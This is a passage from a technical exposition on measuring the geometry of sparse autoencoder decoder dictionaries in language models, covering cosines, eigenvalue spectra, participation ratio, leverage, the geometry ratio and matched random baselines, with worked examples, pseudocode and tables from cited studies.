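For the three vectors spaced 120° apart, both eigenvalues are 3/2. Three vectors at −30°, 0° and 30° are clustered around the horizontal axis, and their eigenvalues are 5/2 and 1/2.

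The participation ratio turns the eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²) = F² / ‖Σ‖².

It equals d when all the eigenvalues are the same and 1 when all but one are zero. It is 2 for the vectors at 120° and 9/6.5, or about 1.4, for the crowded ones.

For columns of length one, the participation ratio contains the same information as the mean-square cosine. If q is the mean-square cosine, then

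PR = F / (1 + (F − 1)q).

The participation ratio is often easier to interpret than the root-mean-square cosine. If the columns in the Gemma example were spread evenly over only half of the 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine would rise from 0.019 to 0.028, which looks like a small change. The participation ratio would fall from 2,304 to 1,152. A random dictionary of this shape has a ratio of about 2,020, so a value somewhat below d is not evidence of learned structure.

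The eigenvalues of a random dictionary also vary. For large matrices they follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which in the example puts them between about 2.8 and 13.4, with an average of 7.1. A plot of a trained dictionary's eigenvalues should therefore include this random spectrum as a baseline, because even random columns would look structured against a flat line at 7.1.

Some studies use the covariance matrix of the columns instead of Σ. Computing it involves subtracting the average column, which removes any direction towards which all the columns lean. Such a lean would appear in Σ as a large eigenvalue, so a report should state which matrix it used. Both cosine-based crowding measures are also partly insensitive to a column's sign, because reversing a column leaves Σ unchanged. The eigenvalues of Σ therefore cannot distinguish two nearly identical columns from two nearly opposite ones.

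### Cosines in Gemma 2 2B

*Feature Geometry*, an undated web page, compares the Gemma Scope dictionaries for all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B with random directions. For each layer, it computes the cosine between every pair of the decoder's 16,384 columns, then does the same for random vectors with normally distributed entries, rescaled to length one.

The comparison focuses on pairs of features whose cosine is at least 0.1 in absolute value. For random pairs, this threshold is 4.8 standard deviations from zero, so only about 200 of the 134 million pairs should reach it. The trained dictionaries have more such pairs, with the largest excess in the middle layers, while the first and last layers are closer to random. The page shows the size of the excess only in plots, so the direction of the result is clearer than its magnitude.

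It also compares dictionaries for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31. The instruction-tuned model's columns are considerably more spread out than the pretrained model's at layer 20, but slightly less spread out at layers 9 and 31. The small differences call for caution because two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds can also learn different columns, as discussed in a later section.

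The 9B model has d = 3,584, so a cosine of 0.1 is six standard deviations from zero, and a random dictionary of 16,384 columns would usually have no pair beyond it. Tails from models with different d are therefore easier to compare at a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, 1/√d, than at a fixed cosine.

The page proposes judging how well a layer represents its features by how evenly they are spread, on the grounds that a sufficiently trained model would spread them out to minimise interference. It acknowledges that real models may never reach this arrangement, and it assumes that the SAEs work about equally well at every layer. Heavy tails alone do not show that a layer is poorly organised, because the overlapping features may rarely be active together.

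### Eigenvalue slopes and clusters

Heavy tails in the distribution of pairwise overlaps can come from crowding, clusters of similar columns, or opposite pairs. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for crowding and clusters in the dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B.

To measure crowding, they calculated the eigenvalues of the columns' covariance matrix and plotted the 100 largest against their rank on logarithmic axes. The points lay roughly on a line, as they would under a power law. The slope was −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. These slopes imply that the largest eigenvalue is about 8.7 times the hundredth at layer 12 and about three times the hundredth at the other two layers. In a random dictionary of the example's shape, the largest would be only about 12% larger than the hundredth under the Marchenko–Pastur law.

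This is strong evidence of crowding, especially at layer 12, and it fits the heavier tails in the middle layers. However, the two results are not independent, since both come from the same model and SAE collection. The slopes also describe only 100 of 2,304 eigenvalues, too few to calculate a participation ratio.

Li and colleagues then tested whether latents that fire together also have similar columns. They ran 50,000 documents from The Pile through the model and recorded which latents in a layer-12 dictionary (16K latents, average L0 of 41) fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They clustered the latents by how often they fired together, without using their columns. When they split the latents into two groups, one fired mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text.

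Two tests compared these groups with the decoder:

- The team clustered the same latents again, using only the cosines of their columns. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above its value after random shuffling of the labels.
- A logistic regression predicted each latent's group from its column and was tested on columns it had not seen. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the result with random directions in place of the decoder columns.

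These figures measure how confidently chance can be ruled out, not how closely firing patterns and decoder directions correspond. With 16,384 latents, even a fairly weak relationship would be many standard deviations from chance. The result still matters for cross-talk because it suggests that overlap is concentrated among latents that fire in the same passages, though not necessarily on the same token.

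Two other parts of the study provide weaker evidence. The team searched the decoder columns for parallelograms, in which the difference between two columns matches the difference between another two, as in the example of man, woman, king and queen. They found mostly noise. Clearer parallelograms appeared after they removed irrelevant directions such as word length, but those came from the model's activations for selected words, not from decoder columns.

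The study also estimates a "clustering entropy" for each layer, defined so that stronger clustering gives a higher value. It then cites reduced clustering entropy in the middle layers as evidence that they are strongly clustered, which contradicts the definition. The printed formula for the Gaussian baseline also lacks a factor of ½ on the sum of the log eigenvalues. The entropy results are best set aside until someone recalculates them.

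### Dense latents in opposite pairs

Some of the most extreme cosines in released dictionaries are negative and belong to dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* sets the limit at 10% of tokens. It finds that dense latents tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite decoder columns and nearly opposite encoder rows. To measure this, it gives each latent i an antipodality score:

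s_i = the largest value, over all j ≠ i, of cos(encoder rows i and j) × cos(decoder columns i and j).

Two opposite latents have two negative cosines, so their score, which is the product of the two, is positive. Most dense latents score above 0.9, particularly those that fire on more than 30% of tokens. A cosine's absolute value is at most 1, so a score above 0.9 requires both absolute values to exceed 0.9. Near copies would also score highly, but the study checked for them and found none. The pattern appears in JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in GPT-2 and Gemma.

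Since latent activations cannot be negative, an SAE needs two latents for any direction that the model uses both positively and negatively. Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B are such a pair. In one text, the first was active on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, one was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

The study tested this pair and others by steering, or pushing the model's activation along a latent's direction while it generates text. A language model then judged which latent's example passages each continuation resembled. For this pair, the judge found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 71% when they came from other texts. The direction may therefore represent whichever topics are current, without a fixed meaning at either end.

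Another experiment tested whether dense latents are a by-product of SAE training. The researchers took an SAE for layer 25, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. They also trained a comparison SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the SAE trained without the dense subspace had far fewer dense latents than the comparison SAE. If training alone produced dense latents, they should have reappeared in the remaining directions, so the result supports the view that dense latents reflect something in the residual stream.

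An opposite pair brings the coherence close to 1 and, in the Gemma example, adds as much to the summed squares as roughly 2,000 random pairs. Yet it does little harm to detection, because when one latent of the pair is active, the other direction's inner product with the activation goes down, away from a positive threshold. A report on a released decoder should therefore give the largest positive and the most negative cosines separately. If firing rates are available, it should also state how many of the strongly negative pairs consist of dense latents.

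## Measuring how evenly the features share the space

Cosines compare columns two at a time, and the eigenvalues of the frame operator Σ = ΦΦᵀ describe the dictionary as a whole. Leverage gives each column a number of its own that depends on all the other columns together. As defined earlier, the leverage of column i is

h_i = φ_iᵀΣ⁻¹φ_i.

Three columns in the plane show how it works: φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (0, 1) and φ₃ = (1, 1)/√2, which lies halfway between the other two. Their outer products sum to a frame operator with 3/2 on the diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere. Its inverse has 3/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere. The leverages of φ₁ and φ₂ are the diagonal entries of the inverse, 0.75 each. The leverage of φ₃ is half the sum of all four entries of the inverse, which is 0.5.

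### Leverage as irreplaceability

Suppose someone deletes column i and tries to rebuild it as a weighted sum of the remaining columns. In a wide dictionary there are many ways to do this, so take the one whose squared weights add up to the least. That minimum is

h_i / (1 − h_i).

The proof by Borobia and colleagues takes three steps:

1. The remaining columns have frame operator Σ − φ_iφ_iᵀ. By the standard formula for the smallest solution of a set of linear equations, the minimum is φ_iᵀ(Σ − φ_iφ_iᵀ)⁻¹φ_i.
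2. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after someone subtracts an outer product from it. Here it gives Σ⁻¹ + Σ⁻¹φ_iφ_iᵀΣ⁻¹/(1 − h_i).
3. Multiplying by φ_i on both sides gives h_i + h_i²/(1 − h_i), which simplifies to h_i/(1 − h_i).

In the example, φ₃ = (φ₁ + φ₂)/√2, so the squared weights are 1/2 and 1/2, which sum to 1. Similarly, φ₁ = √2 φ₃ − φ₂, so the squared weights are 2 and 1, which sum to 3. Both sums agree with the formula. As a column's leverage approaches 1, the sum of squared weights needed to rebuild it grows without limit. At exactly 1, the other columns cannot produce that column.

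The SAE may still need a latent whose decoder column can be written as a weighted sum of the other columns with small weights. In the Qwen3-1.7B dictionaries, where the load is 16, the smallest possible sum of squared weights is only 1/15 for a column of average leverage. But these weights are usually spread over thousands of columns, and the SAE adds up only 50 or 100 columns at a time.

The leverages add up to d. Each h_i equals the trace of Σ⁻¹φ_iφ_iᵀ, so their total is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is the d × d identity matrix and has trace d. The average leverage is therefore d/F. In the example, the leverages add up to 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 2.

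### The best linear readout of a feature

Leverage also determines how cleanly a linear readout can isolate a feature. A linear readout of feature i takes the inner product of a vector g with the activation. To read the feature's strength correctly, g must have unit gain, meaning gᵀφ_i = 1. The squared inner products of g with all F columns sum to gᵀΣg. Feature i contributes 1 to this total, so the squared cross-talk from the other features is gᵀΣg − 1.

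Minimising this under the unit-gain condition is a standard problem with a Lagrange multiplier. At the minimum, Σg must be a multiple of φ_i, so g is a multiple of Σ⁻¹φ_i, and unit gain fixes the multiple:

g_i = Σ⁻¹φ_i / h_i.

For this vector, gᵀΣg equals 1/h_i, so the least possible cross-talk is 1/h_i − 1. Borobia and colleagues point out that Jack Capon used the same optimisation in 1969 for sensor arrays that pick up a signal from one direction at fixed gain while suppressing signals from elsewhere.

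In the example, the best readout of feature 1 is (1, −1/3). It picks up −1/3 of feature 2 and 0.47 of feature 3, and the squares sum to 1/3. Reading feature 1 with its own column, (1, 0), picks up nothing from feature 2 but 0.71 of feature 3, and the squares sum to 1/2. The best readout adds a little interference from feature 2 but removes more from feature 3.

The cross-talk 1/h_i − 1 is the reciprocal of h_i/(1 − h_i), which measures how large the coefficients must be to rebuild column i from the others. The smaller those coefficients can be, the harder it is to read the column without interference.

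This measure of cross-talk gives every other feature the same weight, whether its latent fires on most tokens or on none. A readout tuned to the actual firing patterns could do better, but finding one requires activations.

### From leverages to the geometry ratio

Adding up the least cross-talk for all F features and dividing by the number of ordered pairs gives the least mean-square cross-talk the dictionary admits:

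(1/h₁ + … + 1/h_F − F) / (F(F − 1)).

Dividing this by the Welch floor, W = (F − d)/(d(F − 1)), gives the geometry ratio:

R_geom = d / (F(F − d)) × (1/h₁ + … + 1/h_F − F).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the ratio cannot fall below 1. Applied to the numbers √h_i and 1/√h_i, whose products are all 1, it gives

(h₁ + … + h_F) × (1/h₁ + … + 1/h_F) ≥ F².

The first factor is d, so the reciprocals add up to at least F²/d. R_geom is 1 when they add up to exactly F²/d. This happens only when every √h_i is the same multiple of 1/√h_i, which means that all the leverages equal d/F.

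For the three example columns, the reciprocals are 4/3, 4/3 and 2, which add up to 14/3. This gives

R_geom = 2/3 × (14/3 − 3) = 10/9 ≈ 1.11.

Even with the best readout for each feature, these columns have 11% more mean-square cross-talk than three columns spaced 120° apart. Because the ratio compares squares, the typical cross-talk is only about 5% larger. The highest ratio that Borobia and colleagues found in a released dictionary, 1.2018, corresponds to typical cross-talk about 10% larger than the minimum for a dictionary of that shape.

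### Feature dimensionality

Many readers will have met a similar quantity in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studies small networks that compress many artificial features into fewer dimensions. It defines the dimensionality of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. For columns of length one, the definition becomes

D_i = 1 / (C_i1² + C_i2² + … + C_iF²),

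where C_ij is the cosine of columns i and j, and C_ii = 1. A column at right angles to all the others has dimensionality 1. Two opposite columns that overlap with nothing else have 1/2 each.

In networks with 400 features and 30 hidden dimensions, the measured dimensionalities clustered at particular fractions, such as 2/3 for features arranged in a triangle, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. According to the paper, this structure may be partly specific to its toy model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the same quantity "capacity" and bounds its total by the number of dimensions.

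In the three-column example, the dimensionalities are 0.67, 0.67 and 0.5, while the leverages are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. Dimensionality never exceeds leverage. If feature i is read out with its own column, the squared cross-talk is 1/D_i − 1. The best readout has squared cross-talk 1/h_i − 1, which cannot be larger, so D_i ≤ h_i.

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove the same inequality with Cauchy–Schwarz and show that the two quantities are equal only if φ_i is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying it by Σ changes its length but not its direction. In the example, φ₃ is an eigenvector, but φ₁ and φ₂ are not.

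Since the leverages add up to d, the dimensionalities add up to at most d. *Toy Models of Superposition* reported that they seemed to add up to the number of dimensions when the network packed its features efficiently. Ivanov and colleagues made this precise by showing that the total reaches d only when every column is an eigenvector of Σ. They trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features, between 16 and 512 dimensions, and a wide range of sparsities. The total was always close to the number of dimensions, but fell slightly short when the features were very sparse.

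The experiments used only toy networks, so a released SAE may not behave the same way. For random columns with the Gemma Scope shape in the previous section, the dimensionalities add up to only about 2,020, short of the 2,304 dimensions available.

Leverages can also be uneven when the total is d. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in one plane, and "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the perpendicular axis. Every column is an eigenvector of Σ, so dimensionality equals leverage: 2/3 for each column of the triangle and 1/2 for each column of the pair. The total is 3, the number of dimensions, but the leverages are unequal and R_geom is 1.05. The toy networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* learned this arrangement.

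For a released decoder, D_i describes the result of reading a feature with its own column, as is common, and h_i describes the best result a linear readout could achieve. The gap between them shows how much a better readout could reduce the interference.

### Computing the ratio with d × d matrices

The formulas involve all F columns, but they can be computed without forming an F × F matrix. The pseudocode below computes the leverages and R_geom. If the user supplies a readout matrix G, with one row g_i per feature, it also computes R_readout, which measures the readout's quality and is explained in the next subsection.

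```
input: Φ, a d × F matrix of rank d with unit-length columns
       G, an F × d readout matrix (optional)

Σ ← d × d matrix of zeros
for each block B of columns of Φ:
    Σ ← Σ + B Bᵀ
L ← Cholesky factor of Σ              (so that L Lᵀ = Σ)

for each block B of columns of Φ:
    solve L Y = B for Y
    h_i ← sum of squares of the column of Y for feature i
check that the h_i add up to d

best ← sum of (1/h_i − 1) over all i
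R_geom ← d × best / (F × (F − d))

if G is given:
    gain_i ← inner product of g_i and φ_i
    stop if any gain is close to zero
    divide each row g_i by gain_i
    H ← Gᵀ G
    R_readout ← (trace(H Σ) − F) / best
```

The Cholesky factor L is triangular, so the equations in the second loop are quick to solve. The solution for column i is L⁻¹φ_i, and its squared length is the leverage, φ_iᵀΣ⁻¹φ_i.

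The last step uses the fact that the squared entries of GΦ add up to the trace of HΣ. Dividing by the gains makes all F diagonal entries of GΦ equal to 1, so subtracting F from the trace leaves the total squared cross-talk. Borobia and colleagues prove this identity and report that their implementation matches a direct calculation with the full F × F matrix to within a relative error of 10⁻¹⁰.

Each pass over the columns takes on the order of Fd² multiplications, and factorising Σ takes on the order of d³, which is less because F exceeds d. For a million-latent dictionary with d = 2,304, the two passes take about 10¹³ multiplications. That is roughly a second on the processor from the previous section, compared with four minutes for a pass over every pair of columns. Σ needs 42 megabytes at 64-bit precision, however wide the dictionary is, and the program can load the decoder one block at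 a time.

A QR decomposition of Φᵀ avoids the loss of precision from squaring very small singular values. It writes Φᵀ as the product QR, where Q is an F × d matrix with perpendicular columns of length one, and h_i is the sum of the squared entries in row i of Q. The number of multiplications is of the same order, but the standard QR method has to hold the whole decoder in memory.

### Separating the decoder from the readout

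Researchers sometimes measure the mean-square cross-talk of a particular readout and report its ratio to the Welch floor. A high ratio can have two causes. The columns may be badly arranged, or the readout may be a poor choice for them. Borobia and colleagues separate the two by writing the ratio as a product:

(cross-talk of the readout) / W = R_geom × R_readout.

R_readout is the readout's cross-talk divided by the lowest cross-talk that any linear readout can achieve for the same dictionary. It is 1 for the best linear readout and larger for any other.

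If each of the three example columns is used as its own readout, the mean-square cross-talk is 1/3, which is 1.33 times the floor of 1/4. The arrangement of the columns accounts for a factor of 1.11, and the readout accounts for the remaining factor of 1.2.

The pseudoinverse of Φ, ΦᵀΣ⁻¹, is a common choice of readout. Its row for feature i is Σ⁻¹φ_i, which is the best readout multiplied by h_i. Scaling each row to unit gain therefore gives the best readout for every dictionary, so R_readout is always 1. A ratio calculated this way measures only R_geom and contains no information about any decoder the network uses. The scaling is essential because the raw pseudoinverse reads feature i with gain h_i, which averages 1/16 at a load of 16. Borobia and colleagues described the raw pseudoinverse as the optimum in the first version of their paper and corrected this in the current version.

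The distinction changed how they interpreted one of their own experiments. They trained networks with 50 hidden units to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs. Some networks minimised the squared error and others the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily. The results for five networks of each kind were:

| Training loss | R_geom | R_readout of the network's own output layer | Range of leverages |
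|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 19.0 | 1.005 | 0.009 to 0.994 |
| Fourth power | 1.0006 | 1.025 | 0.480 to 0.519 |

The networks trained on squared error had far worse geometry but slightly better readouts for the geometry they had, which a single combined ratio would have hidden. Borobia and colleagues attribute the figure of 19.0 to large differences in column length. Rescaling removes these differences from the released decoders, so the figure is not comparable with the ratios of released dictionaries.

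A readout with a low R_readout is not necessarily the best one for a task, because the training loss can depend on more than average cross-talk. In another experiment, Borobia and colleagues kept a random dictionary fixed and trained only the readout. With 100 hidden units, the trained readout's R_readout was about 1.92, nearly twice the minimum cross-talk. Its loss on the training task was still 4.7 times lower than the pseudoinverse's, and it was lower in all ten networks.

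For a released SAE, the encoder rows can replace G, and dividing by the gains removes any dependence on the rows' lengths. The result describes only the linear part of the encoder, because the SAE also adds a bias and sets most latents to zero. The survey by Borobia and colleagues covers only decoders, so it gives R_geom for each dictionary but no R_readout for its encoder.

### When cv(h) and R_geom disagree

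The coefficient of variation of leverage, cv(h), measures how uneven the leverages are by dividing their standard deviation by their mean. Like R_geom, it is lowest when all the leverages are equal, but it can rank two dictionaries differently from R_geom.

The reason becomes clear if we express each leverage as a multiple of the average, r_i = h_i F/d. The r_i have a mean of 1, and the two statistics become

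cv² = the average of (r_i − 1)²

R_geom − 1 = F/(F − d) × the average of (r_i − 1)²/r_i.

The second formula rearranges an identity that Borobia and colleagues prove. The factor F/(F − d) depends only on the dictionary's shape, so the important difference is the division by r_i, which shifts weight from columns with high leverage to columns with low leverage.

| Leverage of a column, as a multiple of the average | Contribution to cv² | Contribution to R_geom − 1, before the factor F/(F − d) |
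|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 81 | 8.1 |

If all the leverages are close to the average, dividing by r_i makes little difference, and the excess of R_geom over 1 is approximately

cv² × F/(F − d).

This estimate works well for random columns. Borobia and colleagues also publish both statistics for every dictionary they measured, so anyone can check how well it holds for trained ones:

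| Dictionary | F/d | cv(h) | Estimated excess | Measured excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random columns, d = 768, F = 4,084 | 5.3 | 0.020 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, layer 1 | 16 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, layer 8 | 16 | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.170 |
| Pythia-160m, widest | 85.3 | 0.469 | 0.223 | 0.073 |

The two Qwen dictionaries have the same shape and the same cv(h) to three decimal places, but their excesses differ by about a quarter. The Pythia dictionary has the highest cv(h) of the four and a smaller excess than either Qwen dictionary.

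For the Pythia dictionary, the explanation must be a group of columns with high leverage. The average of (r_i − 1)²/r_i is at least cv² divided by the largest r_i, so the published figures are consistent only if at least one column has about three times the average leverage or more. For example, the figures would fit a dictionary in which 4% of the columns had 3.3 times the average leverage and the rest had 0.91 times the average. The high-leverage columns raise cv(h) a great deal but add much less to the cross-talk, because they are themselves easy to read.

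The measured excess for layer 8 of Qwen3.5-2B is above the estimate, which suggests that columns with low leverage matter more there. This evidence is weaker, because the same kind of bound shows only that at least one column has less than about 80% of the average leverage. If the leverages were spread evenly between 38% and 162% of the average, cv(h) would also be 0.356, and the excess would be 0.178, slightly more than the measured value. Either a tail of very low leverages or a wide symmetric spread could therefore explain the figures. A histogram of the r_i on a logarithmic scale would distinguish the two.

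Borobia and colleagues conclude that cv(h) is the wrong summary because it can change while R_geom stays the same. This is right for measuring cross-talk. But the sensitivity of cv(h) to high leverages is useful for finding directions that the rest of the dictionary cannot easily replace. They also report that the gap between the harmonic and arithmetic means of the leverages ranks their 40 matrices almost perfectly by excess. That is nearly a restatement of the formula for R_geom, so it is not independent evidence for R_geom.

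A good report gives both statistics along with a few percentiles of r_i, such as the 1st, 50th and 99th. The program has already computed every leverage, so the percentiles take almost no extra computation.

### Poor dictionaries with a perfect ratio

An R_geom of 1 means only that the leverages are equal. The repeated orthonormal basis described earlier has an R_geom of 1 even though no readout can distinguish its duplicate columns. With two dimensions and two copies, its columns are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so Σ is twice the identity matrix and every leverage is 1/2.

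Four columns at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° also have a frame operator equal to twice the identity, so they have the same leverages, dimensionalities, mean-square cosine and participation ratio as the repeated basis. But any single active feature is easy to identify in this dictionary, because its own inner product with the activation is 1 and the others are at most 0.71. Only the list of nearest-neighbour cosines distinguishes the two dictionaries.

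R_geom can also miss severe crowding among distinct columns. Suppose six columns in three dimensions are evenly spaced around a narrow cone, each 10° from its axis. By symmetry they all have a leverage of 1/2, so R_geom is again 1. But the cosine between neighbouring columns is 0.985, and the participation ratio is only 1.06 out of a possible 3.

The best readout can still reach the Welch floor here because it magnifies the small differences between the columns. If the columns serve as their own readouts, R_readout is 4.6. Each vector in the best readout has a length of about 3.9, so it also magnifies noise in the activation by that factor compared with a readout of length one. Borobia and colleagues acknowledge that their ratio does not measure robustness to noise. Reporting the participation ratio as well is therefore important for a dictionary with crowded columns, such as the one for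 layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

Uniform leverages and widely separated columns together do not guarantee that a decoder can recover the active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of the three vectors at 120°, which have an R_geom of 1 but, as shown earlier, cancel to zero when all three features are active. Guarantees for decoders that search for a sparse explanation of the activation depend on a stronger property, restricted isometry. It requires every sufficiently small set of columns to be nearly perpendicular, so that any weighted sum of them has close to the length it would have if they were exactly perpendicular. The repeated basis does not meet this requirement even for sets of two columns.

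## Choosing a random baseline

A geometry ratio of 1.05 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Any finite set of columns has somewhat uneven leverages, and SAE training might add more unevenness regardless of what the language model has learned. A matched control shares some properties with the released dictionary and is random in every other way. If the control and the dictionary have different ratios, the shared properties cannot explain the difference.

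| Control | What it shares with the released dictionary | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian columns | d and F | The value follows from the dictionary's shape |
| Random tight frame | d and F | The difference comes from sampling noise in the Gaussian control |
| Random columns with the dictionary's own covariance | d, F and the spread of the columns over directions | The columns merely favour some directions over others |
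| SAE with a frozen random decoder | d, F, language model, data and training recipe | Good quality scores require learned directions |
| SAE trained on a randomly initialised model | d, F, model architecture, data and training recipe | Fitting an SAE produces the value on any model |

Operating sparsity has to match too if the statistic depends on it. Cosines and leverages do not.

### Independent Gaussian columns

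This control is a d × F matrix of independent standard normal numbers with every column rescaled to length one, so that each column points in a uniformly random direction. Borobia and colleagues drew one such matrix for each of seven shapes in their survey, with loads from 4.5 to 85.3. R_geom ranged from 1.0000 to 1.0005 and cv(h) from 0.005 to 0.020.

Untrained columns come closer to the Welch floor than any released dictionary in the survey, so closeness to the floor is not evidence of learning.

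A short calculation explains why the controls score so well. The leverage of column i is h_i = q/(1 + q), where q = φ_iᵀS⁻¹φ_i and S is the frame operator of the other columns. A random φ_i is independent of S, so q varies between columns only because the eigenvalues of S are unequal. If those eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, then to leading order

cv(h)² ≈ (2/F)(1 − d/F)

R_geom − 1 ≈ 2/F.

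The activation dimension drops out of the second formula. It agrees well with the values that Borobia and colleagues published for random columns, including the small matrices from their toy experiments:

| d | F | Estimated excess, 2/F | Published excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.0200 | 0.0187 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.0050 | 0.0049 |
| 400 | 800 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
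| 768 | 4,084 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |

Readers can check a new implementation against the 2/F excess. The control needs the same column scaling as the released decoder, because without it the excess is about 2/d, which is larger by a factor of F/d. In toy experiments on random matrices with d = 100 and F = 200, the ratio is 1.0100 with column normalisation and 1.0209 without it.

Each of the seven controls is a single draw. That is enough for R_geom, which averages over thousands of columns, so repeated draws at F = 4,084 should differ by only about 0.00001. The coherence varies much more because it depends on a single pair of columns. A study that reports it should draw the control several times, which takes seconds per draw, and give the range.

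### Random tight frames

In a unit-norm tight frame every leverage is d/F, so R_geom is exactly 1. One way to build a random one is to start from Gaussian columns and repeat two steps:

1. Multiply the matrix by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the frame operator the identity.
2. Rescale every column to length one, which disturbs the frame operator slightly.

For wide matrices, the leverages are nearly equal from the start, so a few rounds are usually enough. The program can stop when the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ agree to within a stated tolerance.

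Borobia and colleagues list this as a control they lacked. Adding it would hardly change their conclusions about released dictionaries, since the Gaussian controls are at most 0.0005 above the floor and the smallest excess for a released dictionary is 0.0055.

It matters more for small matrices. At d = 50 and F = 100, their networks trained on the fourth power of the error have an R_geom of 1.0006, against 1.0187 for random columns. A random tight frame would do better than both without any training on the task, so the networks' advantage over random columns could come entirely from equalising the leverages.

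### Random columns with the dictionary's own covariance

Trained columns often point in some directions more than others, whereas Gaussian columns have no preferred direction. For example, Li and colleagues found strong crowding in the layer-12 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. A dictionary could therefore differ from the Gaussian control for this reason alone, with no further organisation among individual features.

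A control for this explanation takes its mean and covariance from the released decoder:

1. Compute the average column m and the covariance matrix K of the columns around it.
2. Find the Cholesky factor A of K, so that AAᵀ = K.
3. For each new column, draw d independent standard normal numbers z and compute m + Az.
4. Rescale the new columns to length one.
5. Compare the control's participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions its columns occupy, with that of the released decoder.

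The last step is needed because rescaling slightly weakens the dominant directions. If the two ratios differ noticeably, the covariance in step 2 needs adjusting.

We can estimate how uneven the leverages of this control will be without drawing it. We ignore the average column and let C = Σ/F, whose eigenvalues sum to 1. Each column starts out as x = C^(1/2)z.

1. Before rescaling, the leverage of x is about |z|²/F. It doesn't depend on C, because an invertible map leaves leverage unchanged.
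2. Rescaling x to length one divides its leverage by its squared length, zᵀCz. Columns that lie mostly in crowded directions start out long, so they end up with low leverage.
3. Relative to their means, |z|² has variance 2/d and zᵀCz has variance 2/PR, where PR is the participation ratio. Their relative covariance is 2/d.
4. The relative variance of the quotient is therefore about 2/d + 2/PR − 4/d, which gives

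cv(h)² ≈ 2(1/PR − 1/d).

If the columns are spread evenly, PR equals d and the estimate is zero, leaving only the small sampling noise of the Gaussian control.

Two of the Qwen dictionaries described earlier, both with d = 2,048, have a cv(h) of 0.356. For covariance alone to produce that value, PR would have to be near 16. The approximation is rough when PR is that low, and about 20 directions with equal variance would produce the same value if they held nearly all the variance.

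Either figure would mean extreme crowding. At a PR of 16, the root-mean-square cosine between columns would be about 0.25, eleven times the value for random directions. At a PR of 500, covariance would produce a cv(h) of only about 0.055, which would account for 2% of the observed variance in leverage.

Borobia and colleagues did not run this control, so uneven variance across directions remains a possible cause of the excess they found. The participation ratio would give a quick indication of whether it is, since the program has already formed Σ to compute the leverages. A proper comparison still needs the control, because the estimate does not use the full set of eigenvalues.

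The participation ratio determines the mean-square cosine, so this control has the same value as the released dictionary, apart from small errors. It is therefore useful for testing nearest-neighbour cosines but not average overlap. If the released dictionary has many more close pairs than the control, crowding into a few broad directions does not explain the excess.

### An SAE trained on a randomly initialised model

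None of the controls so far involves SAE training. Fitting a TopK SAE might make leverages uneven on any input, in which case the excess would be a by-product of the method. Testing this requires training a second SAE with the same recipe on activations from an untrained model.

EleutherAI's two sets of dictionaries for SmolLM2-135M provide this comparison at ten layers. Each decoder has d = 576 and F = 36,864. The results from Borobia and colleagues are:

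| Columns | R_geom | cv(h) |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs for the trained model | 1.0105–1.1351 | 0.090 or more |
| SAEs for the randomly initialised model | 1.0038–1.0065 | 0.060–0.078 |
| Independent Gaussian columns | About 1.0001 | 0.007 |

The trained model's dictionary has the higher ratio at all ten layers, and the two ranges do not overlap. Its ratio ranges from 1.0105 at layer 3 to a peak of 1.1351, and is 1.0319 at the deepest layer sampled. The random model's ratio barely changes with depth.

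Borobia and colleagues conclude that the excess comes from what the model learned rather than from fitting an SAE. The pair is good evidence that training an SAE on arbitrary activations does not produce an excess of 0.1351. At that layer, the random model's dictionary accounts for at most 5% of the excess.

The case is weaker at layer 3, where the trained model's excess is 0.0105. The random model's largest excess is 0.0065, so fitting alone could account for more than half of the layer-3 value. The random model's dictionary also stays above the floor, although the paper describes it as returning there. Its cv(h) is about ten times that of the Gaussian control, and its excess is roughly 70 to 120 times larger. Fitting an SAE to a random model therefore makes leverages more uneven, but the effect is small compared with most of the trained model's excess values.

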